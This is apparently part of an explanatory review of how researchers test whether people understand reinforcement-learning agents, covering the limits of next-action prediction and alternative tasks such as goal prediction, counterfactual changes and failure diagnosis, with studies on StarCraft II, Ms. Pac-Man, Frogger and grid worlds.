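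## Why does the method show only a small part of a policy when there are many actions?

A next-action question tests one action in one state at one step. When an agent has many actions, researchers can't offer all of them as answers, so a correct prediction rules out only the few alternatives listed. The number of states and the length of the task also limit how much of the policy the method shows, and would do so even if the agent had only two actions.

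### Too many actions to list

The clearest case is the full game of StarCraft II, in which a player controls hundreds of units and buildings at once. In Google DeepMind's (2019) setup for its agent AlphaStar, each step has about 10²⁶ legal actions on average. A hypothetical example shows why the number is so large. A player with 50 units can select any of 2⁵⁰ groups, or about 10¹⁵. If each group can receive any of 20 orders at any of 10,000 points on the map, the player already has more than 10²⁰ possible actions.

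Reading 10²⁶ actions at one per second would take about 3 billion billion years. Letting people describe the action in their own words doesn't help much, because an exact match is nearly impossible. Someone who predicts an attack with 49 marines when the agent sends 50 would be marked wrong. Researchers therefore show only a few of the actions, merge them into broad categories, or simplify the game.

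Asking people to choose from a few actions doesn't test whether they would have thought of the right one themselves. Suppose a participant expects the agent to retreat, but "retreat" isn't on the list. They may choose "attack" because it seems the most likely of the listed actions, and be correct even though they misread the situation.

The wrong options also determine how hard the question is. In another invented example, the agent sends all its marines to attack the enemy's nearest base, and participants choose between this action and three alternatives.

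| Wrong options | What people need to know to answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Build a refinery; scout an empty corner; cancel an upgrade | A battle is about to start |
| Retreat; defend the agent's own base; wait for more marines | The agent is ready to attack |
| Attack a farther base; attack the enemy's workers; attack with half the marines | Which target the agent prefers and how much force it uses |

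The chance level is 25% in every row, but the same participants could score very differently from row to row. Options drawn at random from 10²⁶ would mostly be absurd or almost identical. People's real mistakes are a better source of wrong options. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used wrong answers from an earlier study to find common misconceptions. Where no wrong path was clearly the most common, it grouped paths that implied the same false belief, such as two routes through mud that make sense only if crossing mud carries a smaller penalty than two extra moves. The study used these paths for teaching, but researchers could choose wrong options for a prediction test in the same way.

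Merging actions makes a complete list possible but leaves the choices within each category untested. In the reduced StarCraft II match with four actions, "attack" covered attacks on any target. An agent that sends its marines one at a time to be killed and an agent that sends them together would both be attacking. Koujalgi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a row of traffic cones. People can predict whether the car will hit any cones, which is a yes-or-no question, or which cone it will hit. Someone who answers the first question correctly may not know the answer to the second.

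Simplifying the game avoids both problems, but the result then applies to a different agent.

An agent with many available actions can still be easy to predict if it uses only a few of them. In the *ReShap* experiments, one Ms. Pac-Man agent had nine actions available but took the same one throughout its recorded games. An agent in RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions, also repeated a single action throughout, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted either agent perfectly.

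### When actions are continuous

Some agents choose a number, such as a steering angle, instead of an item from a list. Hardly anyone will predict the exact number, so researchers need a margin within which a prediction counts as correct.

The tolerance determines the chance level. Suppose a car can steer up to 30° either way. With a tolerance of 3°, a random guess is right about 10% of the time, unless the agent's angle is close to the limit. Doubling the tolerance doubles this to about 20%. A wider tolerance could therefore raise everyone's accuracy even if they understood the car no better.

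A single tolerance is also unlikely to suit every state. An error of 3° may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash beside a lorry. If the agent provides Q-values, researchers can instead accept any action whose Q-value is close to that of the agent's own action, which is a form of partial credit.

The problem gets worse when an action consists of several numbers. The walking robot in BipedalWalker has four motors. If a participant has an independent 80% chance of predicting each motor's value closely enough, they will be right about all four only 41% of the time. Researchers could ask about one motor at a time, but then they wouldn't learn whether the participant understands how the motors work together.

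Dividing the range of steering angles into categories such as "left", "straight" and "right" makes the question easier to answer, but it puts some nearly identical angles in different categories. If "left" starts at 5° and the car steers 5.1°, a prediction of 4.9° is counted as incorrect, while a prediction of 30° is counted as correct.

### A few states out of very many

Each question covers only one state, even when the answer set is complete. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) point out in *Agent Strategy Summarization* that describing a system's behaviour in every state is usually infeasible. A self-driving car's decisions depend on its speed, the weather, the road and much else. Even an experienced driver may never have considered what to do if a tyre on the car in front explodes.

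A task with only 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion, so eight questions cover fewer than one in 100 million. Even so, if researchers draw the test states at random from those the agent visits, people's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of their accuracy across all the states the agent visits, just as an opinion poll can represent a large country. The estimate's precision depends on the number of questions and hardly at all on the number of states.

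Eight questions give only a rough estimate of a person's accuracy, though. Someone whose true accuracy is 69% will still get all eight right about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that a person's accuracy is at least 95%, researchers would need 59 correct answers in a row.

A good average can also hide a serious misunderstanding of a rare situation. Suppose the soldier in the grid world follows either a guard policy, which puts protecting the villager first, or a hunter policy, which always goes for the nearest skeleton. The shares in the table are invented.

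| Situation | Share of states visited | Guard | Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skeletons in sight | 80% | Patrol north | Patrol north |
| Skeleton beside the soldier, villager safe | 15% | Attack | Attack |
| The only skeleton is beside the villager, to the north | 4% | Move north | Move north |
| One skeleton beside the soldier, another beside the villager | 1% | Move north | Attack |

The policies differ only in the last row, where the villager's life depends on the choice, so a participant who mistakes a guard for a hunter will answer every other question correctly. A test of eight randomly chosen states will omit the last row 92% of the time, and even a test of 59 will omit it 55% of the time. The participant could therefore get a perfect score while being wrong about the agent's purpose.

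Real agents can be hard to tell apart for the same reason. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that two good agents may consider the same states important and act alike in them, even if their policies differ in many other places. They developed a method that looks for the differences directly:

1. Run one agent and, at every step, check what the other would do.
2. When the agents disagree, let the second one go its own way for a few steps, then return it to the point of disagreement.
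3. Compare the values of the states the two agents reached, using both agents' estimates. A large difference means the disagreement mattered.

The comparison in the last step is needed because some disagreements are trivial. For example, two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the others scored 55,000 and 50,000. People watched video summaries of two agents and chose the better player. Those who saw where the agents disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw a separate summary of each agent's important moments. The disagreement videos also showed both agents on screen together, which may have helped by itself.

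Researchers could use the same idea to choose questions for a prediction test. They would compare the agent's policy with one that people might wrongly attribute to it, such as the hunter's, and ask about states where the two policies choose different actions.

### Finding the states that matter

Another weakness of random sampling is that many of an agent's decisions have little effect. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) measured this in trained agents in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. In randomly chosen states, they replaced the agent's action with a repeat of its previous one and recorded whether the run still succeeded. They gave the highest ranks to states where the replacement tended to coincide with failure. They then let the policy choose actions only in the top-ranked states and repeated the previous action everywhere else.

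In CartPole, this simplified agent kept 90% of the original performance while using the policy's own choice in only about 22% of steps. A randomly drawn CartPole question may therefore be about a push that hardly matters. The figure was 42% for Pong and 93% for Space Invaders, so the problem is much greater in some games than others. The higher figures may partly reflect a crude ranking, since describing Breakout's screen by the positions of the ball and paddle, instead of by a blurred image, reduced its figure from 54% to 41%.

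The spread of Q-values is a quicker way to find important states. HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between the best and worst actions, while Amitai and Amir's version uses the gap between the best and second best. In this invented example, the two measures rank the states in opposite orders.

| State | Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path beside a cliff | 10, 9.9, 9.8, −50 | 60 | 0.1 |
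| Fork in the path | 10, 4, 3, 2 | 8 | 6 |

Beside the cliff, the agent only has to avoid falling off, and the three actions that do so are nearly tied. The fork makes a better prediction question because one action is clearly best. With only two actions, the gap between best and worst is the same as the gap between best and second-best. With hundreds of actions, one is nearly always terrible, so a large gap between best and worst is weak evidence that the agent faced a meaningful choice.

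Important states aren't necessarily informative, either. Luss and colleagues found that selecting states by the gap between the best and worst actions gave moments when a Pac-Man agent was right next to its food. Eating is then much better than moving away, but few people would need an explanation to predict that the agent will eat. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), states with the largest differences tend to show an agent at its best, so researchers need other criteria to reveal its limitations. Pouget and colleagues similarly found that a good and a poor CartPole policy chose the same action 80% of the time in the most important tenth of states, and differed mostly in the lower-ranked ones.

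Selecting more varied states helps a summary show more of the policy. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a version of HIGHLIGHTS that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This prevents one kind of dramatic moment from filling the whole summary. Amir and colleagues also suggest considering how likely each state is, so that a summary can include both common and rare situations.

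Small selections can still mislead by accident. In a second experiment by Amitai and Amir, one motorway agent had learned to keep its distance from other cars, but all five clips in its HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show it in the bottom lane. People did badly on one of the questions comparing it with an agent rewarded for driving in that lane.

Researchers could include both random and specially chosen states in a test, but they should report the results for each separately. Accuracy on the chosen states shows whether people understand important or unusual decisions, but doesn't estimate how often they would be right in ordinary play.

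### One step out of hundreds

Even a CartPole episode can last 500 steps (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023, *ASAP*), so one question covers 0.2% of it. Full games of StarCraft II are much longer. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes games of about ten minutes with tens of thousands of time-steps and thousands of actions.

Someone who can predict single actions may not be able to predict a long sequence of them. If each prediction is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of getting n in a row right is pⁿ.

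| Accuracy per action | 5 in a row | 20 in a row | 100 in a row | 500 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Errors are rarely independent, because they tend to cluster in situations that a person misunderstands. Suppose two people each predict 90% of actions correctly over many runs of 20 actions. One gets everything wrong in a tenth of the runs and everything right in the others, so 90% of this person's runs are perfect. The other makes exactly two mistakes in every run and never gets a perfect one. A test of isolated actions would give both people the same score.

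If people have to predict 20 actions in advance, one early mistake can lead them to imagine a state that the agent never reaches. Their later predictions may then be wrong even if they understand the policy. Showing them the result of each action before they predict the next avoids this, because every prediction then starts from the agent's true situation.

Imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has a similar problem. A mistake can take the program into states that the expert's examples didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains a known result about this with a short calculation. Suppose the program errs with probability ε at each step and fails at every step after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and in a task of H steps it loses the program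 H − t + 1 of them. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and adding them up gives an expected loss of at most about εH². While mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the loss.

With an error rate of 10% and a horizon of 20, the program would lose about 12 steps on average. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose only two.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) shows that this growth can be kept proportional to the horizon if the program also gets the expert's answers in states it reaches by itself. Predict-then-see studies are similar in that people get the right answer after each prediction and continue from there.

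The comparison with imitation learning is limited because a participant's wrong answer doesn't change what the agent does. Errors therefore can't compound across separate questions about single actions, but they can when people predict a sequence of actions in advance or take control from the agent.

Which actions a simplified policy gets wrong can matter more than how many, so its rate of agreement with the agent can be a poor guide to the outcome of a long run. In the *ReShap* experiments on LunarLander, a decision tree chose the same action as one trained agent in 78% of states, and a logistic regression model, which calculates a probability for each action, did so in 73%. But when the simplified policies controlled the spacecraft, the tree earned only 45.6% of the agent's score, while the logistic regression earned 198.4%.

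Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in control problems that look harmless, whereas with discrete actions they grow at most polynomially. An error that grows by 10% per step is nearly seven times as large after 20 steps and almost 14,000 times as large after 100. The result applies to fairly simple copying policies, and more sophisticated policies or sufficiently varied expert examples can reduce the problem. It suggests that a person who predicts each steering angle approximately may still be unable to predict where the car will end up.

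### Which problems would remain with two actions?

Gyevnar and Towers argue that next-action prediction is difficult to set up when there are many discrete actions or when actions are continuous, that its answers may be easy to guess, and that it explains little over long horizons. They add that researchers would need to review hundreds of explanations to follow an agent through a whole task, and might still struggle to understand its overall rationale.

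A large action space causes only one of these drawbacks, the difficulty of setting up the test. Guessing correctly is easier with fewer actions, and a long horizon is a problem for any agent. CartPole has two actions, so every question can list both, but a handful of questions still covers very few states and reveals little about how the agent's choices combine over 500 steps.

When an agent has more actions, more policies remain possible after an incomplete test. Suppose a policy covers only ten states and a test reveals the agent's action in eight of them. With two actions, there are 2² = 4 ways to fill in the other two states. With 36 actions, there are 36² = 1,296. In both cases, more than one policy remains possible because the test left out two states.

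### The case for explaining whole policies

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) object to explaining one decision at a time because such explanations leave out the actions that are likely to follow. Without these, a supervisor can't judge the system's overall competence or decide whether to trust it. The same objection applies to testing people on one decision at a time, since someone can pass the test without knowing whether the agent will eventually succeed.

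Topin and Veloso propose a policy graph, similar to those that later researchers tested on people in MountainCar. Their program builds it in four steps:

1. Group the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them.
2. Find the feature that makes the most difference to the expected future reward within a group, and split the group by that feature.
3. Repeat until no feature makes much difference within any group.
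4. Count how often the agent moves from each group to every other, and label the arrows between groups with these probabilities.

One test of this used a made-up manufacturing task in which the agent produces an item from parts that may themselves need other parts. Each additional part doubles the number of states, and the largest version had more than a billion. The number of groups of states that the agent treats alike grew more slowly than the number of parts. This weakens the argument that a few questions can't cover a large state space, because if a group contains millions of states, one question about each group could cover most of the policy.

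The graph also predicted actions several steps ahead. Its predictions were consistently correct when each action had only one possible result, but became less accurate with each further step when results depended on chance. Topin and Veloso designed the task themselves, with yes-or-no features and clear dependencies between parts, and did not test the graph with people. The states of an agent that plays from images may not divide so neatly.

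### When a question about one decision is enough

When someone wants to understand a single decision, the test should be about that decision. Gyevnar and Towers begin with a user who asks, "Why did you take action A?" After an accident, for example, an investigator may want to know why the soldier abandoned the villager at a particular moment, which a summary of the whole policy might not include. The investigator already knows what the soldier did, so a useful test would be to change one detail, for instance by moving the skeleton a square farther away, and ask the investigator what the soldier would do.

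Local and global explanations can also be combined. Bekkemoen and Langseth recommend using an overview of the policy to find states where the agent's action is worth explaining. Those states would also be good ones to use in test questions.

Researchers can test more of a policy by asking people to predict more than one step. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 39 people predicted a robot's whole path through new grid worlds. In one task, a taxi robot had to deliver a package while avoiding mud, and each move reduced its reward. A predicted path can show whether people know how long a detour the robot will take to avoid mud, which a predicted first move may not. The study compared three ways of practising and found no significant difference in how many predicted paths were right or in how much reward the wrong ones lost. Its author suspects that the taxi task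 was too easy and the other task too hard.

Longer predictions also bring back the problem of too many possible answers. Even with two actions, there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 steps. Alabdulkarim and colleagues avoided this in MiniGrid by asking only whether the agent's route would go up or down. That question was easy to answer, but it didn't test whether people could predict the individual moves.

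## Which other tasks test what next-action prediction misses?

People can predict most of an agent's actions without knowing its goal, as in Gajcin and Dusparic's dragon-shooting study. In other tasks, researchers ask people directly about aims, failures and preferences. These tasks usually need something that next-action prediction does not, such as extra agents, hand-made answer options or an environment the researchers have altered.

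### The agent's aim

In goal prediction, people see an agent in some state, with an explanation, and choose its overall goal from a list. To score the answers, researchers need to know the agent's true goal, which they can't simply read from its neural network. Gyevnar and Towers suggest training several agents in the same environment, each on a different reward function, and describing each function in plain words. The correct answer is the description of the reward function that the agent was trained on. For the soldier in the grid world, the options might be to protect the villager, to do nothing but kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible.

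*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes how this worked in the Ms. Pac-Man study with 100 people. Four agents played the game for different rewards. The table shows how many answers were correct, out of about 100 for each combination of goal and explanation.

| Goal | Reward in training | Video of a similar situation | Forecast of rewards | Next action only |
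|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 per dot | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 per pill or ghost | 69 | 31 | 18 |
| Survive | 0.5 per step alive | 58 | 27 | 46 |
| Lose a life | −0.5 per step alive | 45 | 51 | 26 |

The forecasts came from temporal reward decomposition, in which the agent estimates the reward at each future step separately instead of a single total. A language model then summarised the pattern in a sentence. In principle the pattern reveals the goal, since dots bring a reward every two or three steps, pills and ghosts every 20 to 30, and survival at every step. But people recognised only the agent with negative rewards. When the agent was trying to survive, people gave eating dots as its goal 42 times and the right answer only 27 times.

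Even with videos, people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. For the dot-eating agent, people named pills and ghosts 46 times and dots 41 times. The list of goals therefore affects how hard the task is, much as the wrong options do in a next-action question.

Knowing an agent's next action may not reveal its goal, because agents with different goals had the same best action in nine of the study's 20 test scenes. People who knew only the next action chose "survive" 144 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times, although each was correct about 100 times. Their 46 correct answers for the surviving agent may therefore reflect how often they chose "survive" more than any insight into its goal.

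Goal prediction takes a lot of compute because each goal needs its own agent, and Towers trained each one for 10 million steps. The answer key also assumes that every agent learned to pursue its reward. If one didn't, a participant who described its behaviour accurately could be marked wrong. Goal prediction also can't be used to evaluate explanations that name the goal.

In an earlier survey in the same thesis, 26 student volunteers compared video explanations with saliency maps for three Atari games and rated statements such as "Using the explanation, I can predict the agent's next action". They preferred the videos 83.3% of the time, but they never had to predict anything, so their answers couldn't be marked right or wrong. Videos later produced the best scores in the goal study, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the volunteers could have predicted the next action.

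Sub-goals are what an agent is trying to do over its next handful of actions, so they fall between the next action and the final goal. Predicting them would suit long tasks well, and an explanation could mention the next action or the final goal without necessarily giving away the answer. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers write down the reward function but not the sub-goals. If the soldier walks over a bridge towards the villager, its sub-goal could be to cross the bridge, reach the villager or get between the villager and a skeleton.

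Researchers may therefore have to label sub-goals by hand. Towers also tried a program that divides an agent's play into skills, which are repeated sequences of actions with a common purpose. Some of the skills it found lasted a couple of actions and others hundreds, so a person would probably not recognise them all as sub-goals.

### What the agent prefers

When an agent pursues several rewards at once, it is useful to ask how it trades them off. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) asked people which of two rewards, such as those for high speed and changing lanes, a motorway-driving agent prioritised. They trained three agents with different weights on three rewards. One agent's weights were 8 for driving in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed.

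The explanation method COViz shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its policy for seven steps. Viewers see this alternative beside what the agent really did. COViz selects which moments to show by the difference in value between the two final states, much as Amitai and Amir's method for comparing agents does.

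In the first study, 115 people each saw a plain summary of the agent's behaviour, COViz, reward bars, or COViz and reward bars together. On average, they answered 31%, 42%, 45% and 64% of questions correctly, respectively. People who saw the combination did significantly better than each of the other groups. In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation and scored 40% with COViz, 48% with bars and 63% with both. Practice may have helped in that study because the combination always came last, but it can't explain the first result, where each person saw only one display.

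These scores are harder to judge. Guessing between two rewards should be right 50% of the time, yet Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and the bars as better than random when each was used alone. Perhaps there was another answer option not mentioned in the paper. The combined display also included bars for the rejected action, while the bars-only display covered just the chosen one, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra bars.

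People did not much like the display that helped them most. In the second study, 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first.

The answer key is also questionable because it comes from the reward weights, which measure how much the agent earns each time it receives a reward, but not how often it receives one. A small reward collected at every step may influence the agent's driving more than a large one collected only occasionally. A participant who noticed this would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

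### Behaviour in an unfamiliar place

Developers often need to know what an agent will do in conditions it didn't meet in training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict this in a grid world with four rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten videos of the agent in the training environment. They then saw it start in a different room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next, so they were predicting a stretch of behaviour rather than a single move.

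The groups differed in the ten videos they had watched:

| Example videos | Chose the right continuation | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% | 63% |
| Runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action | 15% | 64% |
| Runs in which another program first moved the agent somewhere new | 36% | 69% |

With three options, guessing is right 33% of the time. The third group did significantly better than the others but barely better than chance, even though its videos showed the agent in the kind of place where the test began. The other two groups did far worse than chance, so they must have shared a false expectation. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and people who had only seen the agent do well probably chose that one. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that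 does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

This finding is useful, and a next-action test in the usual room would have missed it. But each group had only ten people, and the researchers designed the policies in the wrong videos to look distinctly different from the real one. More similar alternatives might have produced very different scores.

In the second task, other participants predicted whether the agent would reach its goal. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, which is better than any of the three groups did. A test of this kind needs a balance of successes and failures, or at least a comparison with the best score possible from always giving the same answer.

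### Telling agents apart

A summary of a policy should be specific enough for people to recognise the agent it describes. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tests this with summaries that a language model writes from 50 recorded episodes converted into text. Participants received either this summary or a HIGHLIGHTS video and had to pick out the same agent from three 20-second clips. They did this for an agent that headed efficiently for a key and a door, one that could see only a small area around itself, and one that acted at random.

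The 192 participants did better than chance with both text and video summaries, and neither kind was significantly better than the other (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39 for the three agents). Yet *From Actions to Words*, the later version of the study, reports that 75.5% of people preferred the text. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were also significantly more confident than people who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

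Matching has one advantage over most of these tasks, because its control condition takes almost no work. People without a summary have nothing to match, so they can only guess. However, the result depends heavily on which agents researchers compare. The efficient agent opened the door in 93% of its episodes and the random one almost never did, so a viewer could tell them apart with a very rough idea of either. People with a video summary may also have matched the clips by appearance, without working out what the agent was doing.

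Asking people to choose between agents for a stated purpose tests whether they know which one to use, beyond whether they can recognise each agent. In Amitai and Amir's Frogger study, for example, people picked the better player.

### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual question tells the participant what the agent did in state s and asks for a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. Researchers can accept any altered state s′ where π(s′) ≠ π(s), or ask for one that leads to a particular action. In Gyevnar and Towers' example, the options include removing the nearest skeleton, removing a bridge and moving the villager. Moving the villager three squares closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton first.

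Researchers can easily check an answer by running the policy on the altered state, but finding the smallest change that works is much harder. If a scene has 50 possible changes, showing that a set of three is the smallest that works requires ruling out all 50 single changes and all 1,225 pairs. Explanations that show altered scenes, as RACCER's do, would also give away the answer, so a fair test has to use different states from the ones they explain.

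Finding the cause of a failure is a practical version of the same question. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a game world with fictional recipes, so common sense was not much help. After training, they moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agent fail. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

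The pictures came from a reverse world model. It starts from the state that the right action would have produced and predicts the state that should have come before it, whereas an ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

Participants named the cause by combining one of four objects with one of four phrases, so random guessing would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

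| What the researchers did | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Average | 65% | 27% |

All four differences were significant, and people with the pictures took no longer to answer. The effects are large, but some of them may come from people simply spotting differences between two pictures. If a snapshot shows no stove and the picture beside it does, a person can name the missing stove without understanding much about the policy.

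Singh and colleagues knew the correct cause because they had created it. They also overfitted the agents on purpose, so that a small change would disrupt them. Real failures can have several causes, including faults in the reward or the training, and investigators may never agree on the main one. The study is good evidence that the pictures help people find something unexpected in the surroundings, but it provides little evidence about whether they help people find faults in the reward or the training.

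### Do people perform better themselves?

Some explanations are meant to improve what people do. In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), people played three scored games, watched an expert agent with or without explanations, and then played three more. One experiment used Connect 4, where players drop tokens into a grid and try to get four in a row, and the other used Lunar Lander.

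The explanations gave a purpose for each move, such as placing a token in the fourth column to help control the centre. In a Connect 4 study with 75 participants, people who received these explanations improved significantly more than those who received no explanations, those who received only the agent's actions, and those who received the values of those actions. The program picked the wrong explanation about 14% of the time, but people improved about as much with its explanations as with ones that experts had defined.

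Lunar Lander was harder to explain helpfully, because the agent acts so often that a reason for every action soon becomes repetitive. Among 105 people, only one version of the explanations produced significantly more improvement than no explanation. That version left out reasons that didn't matter at that moment and merged repeated actions, such as firing the left and right engines in turn to straighten the craft.

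Das and colleagues scored each game by its average reward per action:

score = [R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_N, a_N)] ÷ N

R is an expert-defined reward function of the kind used to train the agents, and N is the number of actions the person took. Scoring people with R favours the new explanations somewhat, because R rewards the same things that those explanations describe. A player who learns to make three in a row can earn a higher score without winning more games. Wins or safe landings would be a more independent measure.

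Better play also doesn't show that people understand the agent, because they may have just learned the game from it. An accurate explanation of a bad agent could fail this test, since a person who copied the agent would play worse.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest evaluating human-agent teams by scoring the team's results and counting conflicts, such as teammates blocking each other or attempting the same job. Conflicts are hard to measure. A team may also score well without any explanation, so this test also needs a control group that works without one.

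### Matching the task to the question

Researchers can choose between these tasks by starting from what the intended user wants to know.

| The user's question | A suitable task | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do now? | Predict the next action | Recorded states and a plausible set of options |
| Why did it do this and not that? | Find a change that alters the action | A way to run the policy on altered states |
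| What is it trying to achieve? | Identify the goal, or compare two rewards | Agents trained on different rewards |
| Where is it likely to fail? | Predict success or failure from new starting points | A balanced set of successes and failures |
| Why did it fail? | Name the cause | Failures with a known cause |
| Which agent should I choose? | Pick the better agent for a stated purpose | Several agents and a measure of performance |
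| Can it help me do my own job? | Do the job before and after the explanations | A competent agent and an independent score |

Next-action prediction is still the best test when someone has to respond to the agent's next move. The person controlling the villager needs to know whether the soldier is about to cross the bridge, not just that it generally protects villagers. Similarly, a safety driver deciding whether to take the wheel needs to know what the car is about to do.

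It is also the most practical choice when researchers have only one trained agent and can't retrain it, because they need only a record of what the agent did. It works best when the agent has a small set of distinct actions and the test uses states where a sensible person might expect it to act differently.
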